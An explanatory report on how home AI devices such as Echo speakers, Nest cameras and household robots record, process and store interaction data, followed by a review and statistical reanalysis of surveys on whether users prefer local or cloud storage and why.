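# Local and Cloud Storage of Data from Home AI Devices: What Users Prefer and What Each Protects

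## What does a home AI device record, and where can the data go?

A home AI device is a speaker, display, camera, appliance or robot that senses the people in a home and uses artificial intelligence to respond to them. The most familiar kind is the smart speaker, a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection that answers spoken requests. Amazon's Echo speakers run the voice assistant Alexa, and Google's speakers and displays run Google Assistant or its successor, Gemini for Home. Smart cameras and video doorbells send alerts when something moves in front of them, and household robots carry their sensors from room to room.

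Home AI devices all produce interaction data, meaning whatever a device records or derives from people: audio, video, transcripts, logs and inferences. The data can stay on the device or on another machine in the home (local storage), or go to servers that the device's maker or another company runs (cloud storage). Choosing where to store the data involves more than one decision, because a single sentence spoken to a smart speaker leaves several records in different places, and they last for different lengths of time.

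### Following one request

For example, someone might ask Alexa on a kitchen Echo to turn off the lights and set a reminder to call the dentist at nine.

A home AI device's microphones are on before the user speaks to it. The device holds a short stretch of recent sound in a memory area called an audio buffer and keeps overwriting it with new sound. According to Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant*, these snippets last a few seconds on devices with the older Google Assistant, and none reach Google unless the device detects an activation. Amazon doesn't give a length, but the audio an Echo sends includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, so the device must hold at least that much.

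The wake word is the name that activates the assistant, here "Alexa". A program on the speaker compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of that word. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that, by default, the device stores no audio and sends none to the cloud until it finds a match or someone presses a button. The name "Alex" or a voice on television can trigger the device by mistake. Amazon therefore runs a second check, which its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* call "cloud verification". More powerful software on the company's servers analyses the start of the audio again and ends the stream if it finds no wake word, though some audio has left the house by then. Audio from these "false wakes" can also appear in the user's account history, where the user can play and delete it.

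If both checks succeed, the recording streams to Amazon, with a blue light showing, until the software determines that the interaction has ended. Amazon switches on Follow Up Mode for anyone who joins Alexa+, the newest version of Alexa, so that people can keep talking without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may then mistake a remark to somebody else in the room for a request. The Google Home Speaker, on sale since June 2026, also keeps its microphone open briefly after each response, according to *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026).

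Software on Amazon's servers turns the recording into a text transcript. (Amazon used to let a few Echo models do this at home, but withdrew the option in 2025.) The recording and transcript can be kept for different lengths of time. A user can set both to expire after 3 or 18 months. If the user chooses to save no recordings, Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed the request, but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that chat, unless the user deletes it sooner.

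Google's privacy pages for its Home and Nest devices list transcripts of users' requests and the assistant's replies among the data it uses for Gemini for Home. They list audio recordings only for users who have turned on a setting to share them. By default, Google saves the transcripts in a log called Home History for 18 months, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, though users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. While Home History is on, Google also uses the activity to train AI models. If a user turns it off, Google still keeps the activity for up to 24 hours.

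Next, a language model (AI that interprets and writes text) works out what the speaker wants. Someone who says "the lights" means particular lights in a particular room, so the assistant also uses data the company already holds about the household. For Gemini for Home, this includes the names of rooms, devices and household members, the status of each device, the home's location and anything people have asked the assistant to remember. Alexa can also use calendars, emails, shared documents and linked accounts. Much of this data stays on company servers long after the request.

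Carrying out a request also creates records. A reminder set for nine o'clock has to be stored until then. Amazon may log the status and usage of connected lights, and it may receive a new thermostat setting even when someone changes it by hand. If a request involves another company's add-on, which Amazon calls a skill, that company may receive the content of the request as text, but not the voice recording. With Alexa+, it may receive more. In Amazon's example, when a user asks for a holiday playlist, the music service receives details of earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beaches.

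Finally, the model writes a reply, the speaker plays it, and the company saves the exchange in the account history. Amazon's human reviewers check what the company describes as an extremely small sample of Alexa interactions to correct errors. Google's reviewers may read and annotate interactions with Gemini for Home, but Google says they get audio and video only if the user has separately agreed.

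### Cameras, robots and other sensors

Each kind of data a device senses, such as speech, video or motion, is called a modality, and modalities differ in when the sensing happens. Active-interaction sensing happens only while a person is directly using the device, while continuous sensing happens all the time. A smart speaker falls somewhere between the two, because its microphones are always on but it is designed to send only requests to its maker.

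A security camera starts recording when it detects movement or a recognised event, without a wake word, so it can record people who have not asked it to do anything. Many of them are bystanders, who neither own the device nor set it up, such as guests, children or couriers. Footage is usually kept for a fixed period that depends on the subscription. Google's Nest cameras, for example, keep it for periods such as 5, 10, 30 or 60 days.

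Camera alerts that until recently might have read "animal detected" now describe the event in a sentence. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives the example "dog barking and digging in garden", and the descriptions can also cover sounds, including footsteps, crying and gunshots. Subscribers to Google's top plan get a summary of the day at home every evening and can search their footage by asking questions such as when the dog walker came. MacRumors' *iOS 27 AI Camera Summaries Cost $9.99 for One Camera* (2026) reported that Apple added written descriptions of camera events to the iPhone's Home app with iOS 27.

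Other sensors collect data that a person would not recognise as a recording. Some Echo devices emit ultrasound to detect whether anyone is in the room. One of Google's displays tracks sleep with low-power radar and detects coughs and snores with its microphones.

A fixed camera covers whatever its owner pointed it at, but a household robot can take its camera into other rooms, including the bedroom. The robot also needs sensor data to get around the furniture, so it can't wait for a wake word before it starts sensing. None of this inherently requires the cloud. The Echo Show 10, a display that rotates to face a person walking about the room, uses its own microphones and camera to work out where the person is, and Amazon says it sends no images or video to the cloud for this purpose. However, the remote operator of a teleoperated robot sees what its sensors see, so if the operator works outside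 the home, the images have to leave the home.

### What remains when the recording is gone

Derived data is anything a system makes from recordings, such as transcripts, summaries, profiles, inferred facts, and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a voice, a face or a passage of text so that software can compare it with others). It is stored in separate files, often in separate systems with their own retention rules, so deleting a recording may not delete the data derived from it.

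Amazon discloses that it may keep some information after a user deletes the data it came from. If a user shares a document with Alexa+ and later deletes it, Amazon may keep the text it extracted, its descriptions of any images and its summaries of the contents. If a user deletes recordings and transcripts, Amazon may still keep the resulting reminders and orders, the products the person searched for, and things Alexa has learned, such as a liking for Thai food. It may also keep copies that no longer identify the user and any AI system it has already trained on the data.

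Deleting recordings sometimes also deletes data derived from them. Alexa can recognise a voice using an acoustic model, which Amazon builds from recordings and stores in the cloud. A user who chooses to save no recordings loses that model too. Users can only know whether a particular kind of data is deleted with the recordings by looking it up.

Text reveals what a person said and is far easier to search than sound, but companies' rules tend to protect the audio more. Skill developers get text and no audio. Google does not use audio from its older Assistant for advertising, but it may use the text of the same conversations to choose which ads a person sees. It does not use conversations with Gemini for Home for ads. Restricting audio protects people who worry about a stranger hearing their voice, but it offers almost no protection to people who worry about what they said.

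A device can produce derived data without keeping a recording. With the sleep-tracking display, the sound of a cough stays on the device, and Google's servers receive a note that a cough occurred. Apple may go further. Barr (2026), in *Apple's Flirtation With Surveillance Tech Could Put Its Reputation to the Test*, relays a claim by the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman that the company is working on small home sensors that record no video but use AI to interpret what is happening in each scene. If this rumour about an unreleased product is right, it will be true that the sensors make no recording, even though their purpose is to describe what people do at home.

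### Processing, storage and access

"Local or cloud" combines three questions: where the software processes the data, where the data is stored afterwards, and who can read it. In products on sale now, the answer to one question does not always determine the answers to the others.

If an Alexa user chooses not to save recordings, Amazon processes the audio in the cloud and then deletes it.

HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's system for home cameras, analyses video in the home and stores selected clips in the cloud. When a camera detects motion, it sends the clip over an encrypted local connection to a home hub, a computer in the home that processes or stores data for several devices. If the hub finds something significant in the clip, it encrypts the clip and uploads it to Apple's iCloud servers. The user can view the last ten days of activity from anywhere. Apple's *HomeKit camera security* describes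 this encryption as end-to-end, meaning that only the user's own devices hold the keys and Apple cannot watch the clips it stores. Ring, Amazon's camera brand, offers end-to-end encryption as an option on eligible devices.

A camera can also store video at home and still send part of it to the maker. eufy Security, a camera brand that markets itself on local storage, told customers that all footage stayed on their own devices, but said in the same statement that some products briefly placed small preview images on a cloud server to send phone alerts. According to Mozilla Foundation's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review*, the researcher Paul Moore published evidence in November 2022 that eufy cameras uploaded thumbnails and facial recognition data even with cloud storage switched off, and that the images remained accessible after the user deleted the footage from the app.

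Other people in the home may also have access to the data. Anyone who uses a family's Echo may be able to hear notes that another member asked Alexa to remember. With Gemini for Home, the person who manages the household can let guests and children search the camera history by voice, as Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* explains. Being able to read data is different from having permission to use them. Chamberlain, which sells myQ cameras, has published terms dated January 2027 that allow it to train AI on customers' content. GeekRadar's *myQ's new terms widen what Chamberlain can do with camera footage* (2026) points out that turning off the AI features does not end the licence over that content.

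Researchers have found that many owners have only a rough idea of what their devices record and where the data goes. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of smart speaker users. In one, people's understanding tended to be limited to the home and to leave out cloud processing. In another, many users did not know that the company stored their recordings permanently, or that they could review them.

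Most products use one of four arrangements or a mixture of them. An Echo detects the wake word on the device and processes everything after it on ordinary company servers.

| Arrangement | Where data are processed and stored | Who can read them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | In the device itself | Whoever can get into the device; the maker too, if the software uploads anything | Wake-word detection |
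| On a home hub | On another machine in the home, sometimes with a copy elsewhere | The household; the maker too, if it receives a copy it can decrypt | Apple's analysis of camera video |
| On specially protected servers | On company servers built to discard the data after each request | Nobody at the company, if the protection works | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
| On ordinary company servers | On company servers, for as long as settings and policy allow | The company and its reviewers, within its own rules; anyone who gets into the account | Requests to Alexa or Gemini for Home |

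The name for the protected kind is private cloud processing, and whether it keeps its promise is a technical question of its own.

On-device processing, the top row of the table, means running the speech, vision or language model on the device itself. *Empowering Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such models, lists better privacy as a defining characteristic of this approach because the data need not leave the device. That benefit holds only if the device doesn't send the data later. For example, some Echo devices have a feature called Local Voice Control, which can switch lights on and off by voice without an internet connection. The device handles the request itself, then uploads the recording to Amazon when the connection returns.

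## Do people prefer local storage, and how strongly?

When researchers ask people to consider both local and cloud storage, more say they would let a device record them if the data stays at home. The effect is moderate, and much smaller than the effect of having the device sense only during use instead of all the time. Two larger experiments, on wearable displays and phones, found little or no preference for keeping data on the device. All of these studies measured what people say they would choose, not what they do.

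### What people would let a home robot record

For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), Mathur, Liang and colleagues surveyed 200 English-speaking adults in the United States in April 2026. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most of the survey concerned "social intelligence" in AI, which they defined as the ability to recognise, understand and respond appropriately to human emotions and behaviour. Participants saw pictures of chatbots and robots and rated scenarios such as a home robot that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls.

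In the last part, the researchers asked what data a social robot in the home could use and store. They described four arrangements, in which the robot was either autonomous or teleoperated (controlled in real time by a person elsewhere) and stored its data either locally or in the cloud. For each arrangement, participants could tick any of four kinds of data (speech or video, each sensed either continuously or only during active interaction) or choose "none of the above". The percentages below are shares of all 200 participants.

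| Robot and storage | Speech during interaction | Video during interaction | Continuous speech | Continuous video | Blank answers (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, local | 76.5% | 63.0% | 23.0% | 19.0% | 31 |
| Autonomous, cloud | 68.5% | 46.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 57 |
| Teleoperated, local | 66.0% | 52.0% | 13.5% | 10.0% | 53 |
| Teleoperated, cloud | 61.0% | 42.0% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 72 |

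Local storage leads cloud storage in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The gap is widest for video during interaction with an autonomous robot (63% against 46%) and narrowest for speech during interaction with a teleoperated one (66% against 61%).

When a device senses makes a much bigger difference to acceptance than where it stores the data. Acceptance is between 37.5 and 59.5 percentage points higher for sensing only during interaction than for continuous sensing. More people would accept limited sensing with cloud storage than continuous sensing with local storage. For example, 68.5% would accept an autonomous robot that listens only during interaction and stores the speech in the cloud, while 23% would accept one that listens all the time and stores the speech at home. For video, the figures are 46% and 19%.

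This is awkward for makers of household robots, since the robots also need their sensors to move about. Participants may have had no objection to a robot that uses a camera to navigate but stores no video, since the question was about data that the robot could both use and store. But if a maker wants to store continuous video, keeping it in the home would satisfy only about one person in five.

Differences in percentage points understate how much storage location matters to the few people who are open to continuous sensing. For an autonomous robot, 46 people would allow continuous sensing of speech if the data stayed local, and 18 would if it went to the cloud. For continuous video, the numbers are 38 and 12. In both cases, cloud storage reduces the number of people who would agree by well over half.

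Speech during interaction is the opposite case. 153 people would allow it with local storage and 137 with cloud storage, so at least 90 of the 200 must have ticked both. For many people, then, cloud storage was no reason to refuse. They may still have preferred one option, since the question was only about what they would permit and they couldn't rank the two.

Storage location affects people's willingness to allow video more than their willingness to allow speech, at least during interaction. With local storage, the share of people who would allow an autonomous robot to use video is about 14 percentage points lower than the share who would allow speech. With cloud storage, the gap grows to 22.5 points. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people prefer speech because it reveals less sensitive information about the home. That would also explain why local storage matters more to people for video.

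### Blank answers and missing tests

Mathur and colleagues conclude that participants generally preferred local storage, but their published significance tests compare active-interaction sensing with continuous sensing, not one storage option with another. Each is a McNemar's test, which is used when the same people answer two yes-or-no questions. It leaves out everyone who gave the same answer to both and checks whether the rest favor one option more than chance would explain. All eight results were significant at p < 0.001. For speech with an autonomous robot and local storage, for example, 120 people ticked only active-interaction sensing and 13 ticked only continuous sensing.

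The same test on local against cloud storage would need the number of people who changed their answer in each direction, which the paper doesn't report, but the totals limit how weak the result could be. For video during interaction with an autonomous robot, 126 people accepted local storage and 92 accepted cloud storage. The result would be weakest if as few people as possible, 18, had accepted both. That would leave 108 who accepted only local storage and 74 who accepted only cloud storage, giving a p-value of about 0.014. The true result is almost certainly stronger, because this split would require 74 people to accept storing the video on a company's servers but not at home.

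For continuous speech and continuous video with an autonomous robot, the same worst-case calculation gives p-values below 0.001, which remain significant after correcting for eight tests. For speech during interaction, the worst-case p-value is about 0.15, so the totals alone can't show whether the 8-point difference is more than chance. The differences for teleoperated robots are smaller, and none is certain to remain significant after correction.

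A more serious doubt concerns the people who ticked nothing. In the table's percentages, a blank answer counts as a refusal. The number of blanks rises from 31 for an autonomous robot with local storage to 57 for the same robot with cloud storage. If these people just skipped the question, they should be left out of the calculation, which changes one of the findings.

| Robot and kind of data | Local advantage, counting blanks as refusals | Local advantage, leaving blanks out |
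|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, speech during interaction | +8.0 points | −5.3 points |
| Autonomous, video during interaction | +17.0 | +10.2 |
| Autonomous, continuous speech | +14.0 | +14.6 |
| Autonomous, continuous video | +13.0 | +14.1 |
| Teleoperated, speech during interaction | +5.0 | −5.5 |
| Teleoperated, video during interaction | +10.0 | +5.1 |
| Teleoperated, continuous speech | +7.0 | +8.2 |
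| Teleoperated, continuous video | +5.5 | +6.6 |

When blank answers are excluded, about 91% of people would allow an autonomous robot to use speech during interaction if the data were stored locally, and about 96% would if it were stored in the cloud. This reverses the preference for local storage seen when blank answers are included. For video and continuous sensing, local storage is preferred whether or not blank answers are included.

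The appendix doesn't give the exact wording of the question or explain the blanks, but other figures in the paper suggest that most of them were refusals. People could answer "none of the above", but the published table has no column for it. The counts behind the significance tests show how many people could have chosen that answer without being among the blanks. With an autonomous robot and local storage, 169 people gave some answer and 166 of them ticked at least one speech option, which leaves 3. The other arrangements leave 2, 5 and 4. If the survey software had recorded "none of the above" separately from a skipped question, at most 5 people in 200 would have refused everything while as many as 72 skipped the question, which is hard to believe when the question is about robots recording people at home.

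These participants also skipped very little elsewhere. All 200 wrote an answer to the open question in the same part of the survey, and they left out only 11 of the 7,200 ratings requested in the earlier scenarios. It is therefore much more likely that the software stored "none of the above" as an empty answer than that participants skipped the question.

If so, leaving out the blanks removes the people who object most to each arrangement. More people object to the cloud, so those who remain in the cloud group are unusually willing, which inflates that group's acceptance. On this reading, about 16% of participants would let an autonomous robot record nothing at all if it stored the data locally, compared with about 29% if the data went to the cloud.

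The sample is small, and a percentage based on 200 people can be off by about 7 points either way. Half of the participants used a chatbot every day, but 72.5% had never used a robot, so most were imagining something unfamiliar.

### When a person operates the robot

In every comparison, people were less willing to be recorded by a teleoperated robot than by an autonomous one. Teleoperation reduced acceptance by 9 to 11 percentage points with local storage and by 1.5 to 7.5 points with cloud storage. The reduction was smaller for cloud storage partly because few people accepted continuous sensing with cloud storage from any robot. Only 4.5% would allow a teleoperated robot to sense video continuously and store it in the cloud, the lowest figure in the survey.

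A remote operator also makes local storage less attractive. Averaged over the four kinds of data, local storage gains 13 points for an autonomous robot and about 7 for a teleoperated one. One plausible reason is that keeping the data on the robot would stop the company from storing a copy but wouldn't stop the operator from seeing the room. The instructions gave the example of a person in Canada controlling a robot in Mexico, so participants had reason to picture a stranger in another country looking into their home.

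People were also less interested in using a robot if a human operated it remotely. Mathur and colleagues asked participants whether they would seek out each service for themselves and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. A home robot that notices when someone is overwhelmed with work and suggests breaks scored 0.49 if it was autonomous and 0.43 if it was teleoperated. The fall alarm scored 0.67 if autonomous and 0.63 if teleoperated. One participant called human-controlled robots in homes "a bit of scary thing", but added that much of the worry applied to autonomous AI as well.

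A study of health monitoring at home had a similar result. Jagemann, Baudisch and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people aged 18 to 69 to choose between versions of a smart home system that detects emergencies. The versions differed in several features at once, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. For data processing, 61% preferred AI to human involvement. Who processed the data accounted for 14% of the weight in people's choices, compared with 19% for how reliably the system detected emergencies.

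The majority for AI was not overwhelming, and people who knew more about AI were less likely to be in it. A human who checks an alert may also prevent a false alarm or notice a real one, while a remote operator steering a robot around the kitchen may not. Still, both studies suggest that many people care whether a human sees their data, which is a separate matter from where the data is stored.

### Two experiments with little or no preference

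Participants in the robot survey considered both local and cloud storage, but those in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025) each saw only one option. Bozkir and Kasneci recruited people living in Germany through Prolific and analysed answers from 1,036 of them. Each participant read about a headset or pair of glasses that shows virtual objects and responds to speech. The researchers randomly varied where the software processed the speech: on the device, on the user's own server, or in the speech service provider's cloud. They also varied whether the device blended virtual objects with the real room, and whether it understood only fixed commands or used a language model.

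Participants then filled in standard questionnaires about accepting new technology and their concerns. These are the average scores for three of the measures, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Measure | On the device | On the user's own server | In the provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to use | 2.81 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| Concern about security and privacy | 3.64 | 3.67 | 3.76 |
| Trust | 2.67 | 2.68 | 2.61 |

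The cloud does worst on all three, but the differences are tiny. The researchers had expected people to be less accepting of the cloud, but they found no significant effect of processing location on any measure of acceptance or concern. People were fairly worried about privacy whichever version they read about.

If the three groups were about equal in size, the 0.12-point gap in privacy concern between the device and the cloud has a margin of error of about 0.15 points either way, so the true gap could be zero or about a quarter of a point. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a strong aversion to the cloud, but a mild one could easily have produced this null result.

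Bozkir and Kasneci offer two explanations. People may have grown used to cloud services through products such as ChatGPT, since all but 32 of the participants had used generative AI. Or they may feel "digital resignation", in which people stop trying to protect their data because they think they can't. In that case, they would still dislike the cloud. The questionnaire answers are consistent with both explanations.

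In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany. Participants read about a personal assistant app on a phone or a pair of augmented-reality glasses, which overlay images on the user's view of the real world. The app used eye movements to infer one of 11 attributes, such as stress, a heart condition or sexual preference, and participants rated how comfortable they would be with this. The researchers varied whether the data stayed on the device, went to the app's cloud, or reached friends, work contacts, employees of the app company or the public.

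For 10 of the 11 attributes, participants' concern did not differ significantly between storage on the device and storage in the cloud. The exception was sexual preference, which differed at the 5% level, and one such result in 11 tests can easily be chance. Access by people had a much clearer effect. For 10 of the 11 attributes, participants were significantly more concerned about employees of the app company seeing the data than about the data staying on the device.

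However, the researchers didn't tell participants in the device condition that the data would stay on the device. They assumed participants would infer this because sharing wasn't mentioned. Someone who expects every app to send data to its maker would have imagined much the same thing in both conditions. The survey is therefore better evidence that people object to human access than that they don't care whether their data goes to the cloud.

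Real products don't separate cloud storage from employee access as neatly as the survey did. Amazon's and Google's reviewers can see some of the data their assistants send to the cloud, so a person who accepts cloud storage but doesn't want employees to see their data would have reason to object to both services. They may not realize this if they have only a rough idea of where their data goes.

### Why the results differ

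The German experiment and the robot survey conflict less than they seem to. Bozkir and Kasneci varied only where speech was processed, and the robot survey found its smallest advantage for local storage, at most 8 points, for speech during interaction. The survey's larger gaps were for video and continuous sensing in the home. People may care little about where a spoken command goes and much more about where video of their living room goes. This is a guess, because no study has yet tested it by randomly assigning people to local or cloud storage for a home camera or robot.

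The form of the question probably affects the answers as well. People who read about a single product with cloud processing judge the whole product, and where it processes data is one detail among many. If they instead answer the same question twice, first for local storage and then for the cloud, they can see exactly which detail the researchers changed. This comparison draws attention to storage and may suggest that it ought to matter, but it also helps people notice a difference they would care about if they understood it.

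Answers to a direct comparison are a better guide to what people will do when an app lets them choose between storing footage at home and in the cloud. Answers about a single product are closer to how a shopper would react to a speaker that works in only one way. A company could therefore find that most customers would choose local storage in the settings menu, but few would avoid a product that doesn't offer it.

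People's answers also depend on what they understand by "local." In *Assessing Users' Privacy and Security Concerns of Smart Home Technologies* (2020), Zimmermann, Gerber and colleagues interviewed 42 people in Germany, half of whom had never used smart home technology. They showed each person two sketches side by side. In one, the home sent its data to a company's servers for processing and storage. In the other, the data went only to a personal server in the house, with no internet connection.

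The local home in this study was safer in some ways, because an attacker would have to be physically nearby and no company could misuse the data. But the owner couldn't turn up the heating on the way home or check a camera from work. Some AI features might be missing, and the system wouldn't update itself, so fixing security flaws would take more effort. The researchers describe a tension between people's wishes for security and for functionality. The most common worry unrelated to attacks was losing control, for example by becoming dependent on the technology or being unable to work a device by hand. Of the 42 people, 27 raised this worry, and 22 mentioned technical problems such as outages.

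A local system doesn't need to be as isolated as the one in those sketches. With Apple's HomeKit Secure Video, for example, a hub in the home analyses the video, but the owner can still watch clips from anywhere through iCloud. Still, the interviews show that a researcher's description of "local" can cover much more than where the data is stored. Participants in the robot survey could choose local storage without giving up remote access, updates or any of the robot's abilities. For the earlier scenarios, the researchers had even told them to assume that the AI would perform at least as well as an average human. We can't tell from their answers how many would still choose local storage if it made the robot less capable.

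## Why does it matter to people whether data leave the home?

People who want their data to stay at home talk mostly about who might get hold of it and what those people might do with it, though the home itself also matters to them. However, in a survey of 412 people in China, perceived risk rose only slightly when data left the home, and a promise of encryption cancelled the rise. Many people are also wrong about where their data goes now, which affects how much they think they would gain by keeping it at home.

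### How much riskier does it seem when data leaves?

Zhang and colleagues began with focus groups, in which 21 young owners of voice assistants listed what made data collection seem risky. How far the data travelled came up 14 times, how sensitive it was 13 times, and how widely the company shared it 12 times. The researchers then ran the survey and interviewed 40 respondents.

Each survey participant rated the privacy risk of 35 to 40 combinations of a task and a type of data, such as an assistant using location to recommend a restaurant. They rated each combination from 1 to 7 under several conditions.

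| What happens to the data | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| It stays on the device | 4.59 |
| It travels within the home network | 4.55 |
| It travels over the internet | 4.89 |
| The assistant's provider shares it internally | 4.66 |
| Third-party companies receive it | 4.85 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the home is a critical privacy boundary and that perceived risk surges when data crosses it. Average risk ratings stayed almost the same when data moved from the device to another machine in the home. They rose when data was sent over the internet, but only by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Data that never left the device already scored above the scale's midpoint, perhaps because the instructions had asked people to think of harms such as illegal trading and surveillance. As in the robot survey by Mathur and colleagues, participants also rated all the conditions side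 by side, which draws attention to the differences between them.

The researchers also measured how much people agreed on which condition was riskiest, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement on the ranking) to 1 (everyone gives the same ranking). For the device, the home network and the internet, W was between 0.73 and 0.81 within each category of task, such as health or shopping. W would be 0.75 if everyone ranked the internet as riskiest and split evenly on the other two. For all categories together, however, W was only 0.16. Ignoring ties, W would be roughly 0.16 if 64% of people ranked the internet as riskiest, compared with 33% by chance.

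These results are hard to reconcile, because anyone who rates the internet as riskiest in every category must also rate it as riskiest on average. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy. If the category figures are right, nearly everyone sees slightly more risk once data leave the home, but if the overall figure is right, many people see no increase at all. In either case, the results don't show a sharp boundary at the edge of the home, in the sense of a large jump in perceived risk.

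In the table, people rated sending data over the internet as riskier (4.89) than the provider having the data (4.66), even though data can't reach the provider without travelling over the internet. The wording may explain this. In the researchers' English translation, the internet question is about data "transmitted to the entire broad network", which some people may have taken to mean something close to publication. The provider's score is probably the better guide to views of cloud storage, and it is only 0.07 points higher than the score for keeping data on the device. That would fit the two experiments on glasses and phones, which found little or no difference between the device and the cloud.

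### The reasons people give

The interviewees sounded more certain than the ratings suggest. One said that sending data outside the home was "a complete different category of risk". The interviewers had asked why particular factors increased the risk, which may have encouraged people to describe a big increase.

Some people objected to data leaving the home whatever happened to it afterwards. One felt it was wrong for private conversations "to end up on some random server somewhere". Others felt they had control over their data inside the home and lost that control once the data left.

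People also worried about unknown recipients. One person called third-party companies "strangers", and another compared sharing data with them to hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into the house. A third said there would be nobody to contact if something went wrong. Another likened the spread of data among such companies to ink dripping into water. Some worried about later reuse even when they accepted the original reason for sharing the data. They were also wary of data that an assistant infers. For example, information about the home environment, which an assistant might pick up during a voice game, scored 5.00 for internet transmission.

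Only the first of these objections is about the home as a place. The others are about who has the data and what they can do with it, so local storage addresses them only if it keeps the data from other people. A camera that stores video at home but sends preview images to its maker doesn't fully address them. A cloud service with end-to-end encryption addresses most of them, because the company can't read what it stores.

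The home is also not equally private for everyone in it. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia, found that participants separated "shared" from "private" zones in their homes and placed their speakers accordingly. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who use AI chatbots for emotional support. Some were more afraid of people they knew than of hackers, and one wanted protection from a "snoopy spouse". Keeping recordings on a hub that the whole family can open would not provide that protection.

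People were also less worried about data leaving the home when a service obviously needed it. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, sending a user's location over the internet to call a taxi raised perceived risk by 0.28 points, compared with 0.56 points for sending account details to look at a map.

### What encryption and anonymisation change

Zhang and colleagues also asked about data encrypted before it travelled over the internet. In all five task categories, encryption lowered perceived risk to about the level of data that stayed on the home network, with no statistically significant difference. Much of the extra risk people see in sending data over the internet therefore seems to be that somebody might intercept it on the way.

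Ordinary encryption in transit doesn't stop the company that receives the data from reading, keeping or reusing them. One interviewee made this point, but the ratings suggest that many people found the word "encrypted" reassuring. A company could truthfully say that it encrypts recordings in transit while still letting its staff review them.

Anonymisation reassured people much less about third parties. It significantly lowered perceived risk in four of the five categories, but in four of the five the risk also stayed significantly higher than for data kept on the device. The reduction ranged from 0.01 points for personal preferences in a sound game to 0.22 for email history. Interviewees doubted that companies would really anonymise the data or that it would stay anonymous. One said that "anonymous today might not be anonymous tomorrow", and another couldn't see how anyone would anonymise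 the inside of a home.

### Two theories of privacy

Zhang and colleagues interpret their results with privacy boundary theory, which the communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed to explain how people reveal and conceal personal information. In this theory, people think of private information as something they own. Anyone they share it with becomes a co-owner, and the two need rules about how much to share, who else may have access, and whether the co-owner can pass it on. If a co-owner breaks the rules, the result is "boundary turbulence", and the owner adjusts the rules to regain control.

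The theory originally described relationships between people. Zhang and colleagues extend it by treating the voice assistant as a co-owner and the home network as a spatial boundary. In their version, perceived risk should rise both when almost any kind of data leaves the home and when the provider passes the data to a company the user has never dealt with.

Under contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of its setting. The theory describes each flow by the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it moves, such as a promise of confidentiality. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, a patient may be happy to give medical records to a doctor but not to an employer.

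Where the data is stored isn't one of the five, so the theory predicts that storage location matters only when it changes something else, usually who receives the data or on what conditions. For instance, moving recordings to the cloud might let a company's staff hear them or let the company keep them indefinitely.

Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, used the theory to design a survey of 1,731 American adults. It covered 3,840 possible flows of information from eight kinds of device, including security cameras, door locks and voice assistants. On average, people found it unacceptable for data to go to anyone outside the home unless the owner had agreed. This looks like the boundary Zhang and colleagues describe, except that data can cross it with the owner's consent.

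Opinions were mixed even about devices sending data to other devices in the same home. The type of data also mattered. People were much more willing for a fitness tracker to send exercise data than audio. They were especially opposed to indefinite storage. Bozkir and colleagues found something similar in their eye-tracking survey, where keeping data indefinitely raised concern for 5 of the 11 attributes compared with keeping it for one day, while keeping it for a month made no significant difference.

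### An example where the theories differ

Suppose a woman answers her doctor's health questionnaire by talking to a smart display in her kitchen, and Amazon's servers pass her answers to the doctor. In Zhang and colleagues' version of boundary theory, the assistant becomes a co-owner of the answers, which then cross the boundary of the home. The theory predicts that she will feel more at risk than if the answers had stayed on the display until the doctor's next visit.

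*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) applies contextual integrity and treats a smart display as a medium, like a telephone. On this view, sending a patient's answers through the display is appropriate because the recipient is the doctor who asked for them. The route through Amazon's servers matters only if it gives someone else access to the answers or changes the conditions under which they are shared.

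Now suppose the answers never leave the display, but the woman's son visits and asks it to play them back. The data hasn't left the home, so this wouldn't break a rule based on that boundary. It is still a problem under contextual integrity, because information meant for a doctor has reached a relative. It could also be a problem under Petronio's original theory, without the added idea of the home as a boundary, because the woman never agreed to make her son a co-owner.

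Cuadra and colleagues asked five people aged 62 to 85 in New York about flows like the first one. All five lived alone and had used an Echo Show, Amazon's smart display, for at least five weeks. They all thought it was appropriate to send their health answers to their doctor, but none thought so for an Amazon employee or contractor. For the questions they had asked Alexa, four accepted Amazon as the recipient, and only one accepted the doctor, with some hesitation. "My doctor doesn't have to know everything about me", one woman explained.

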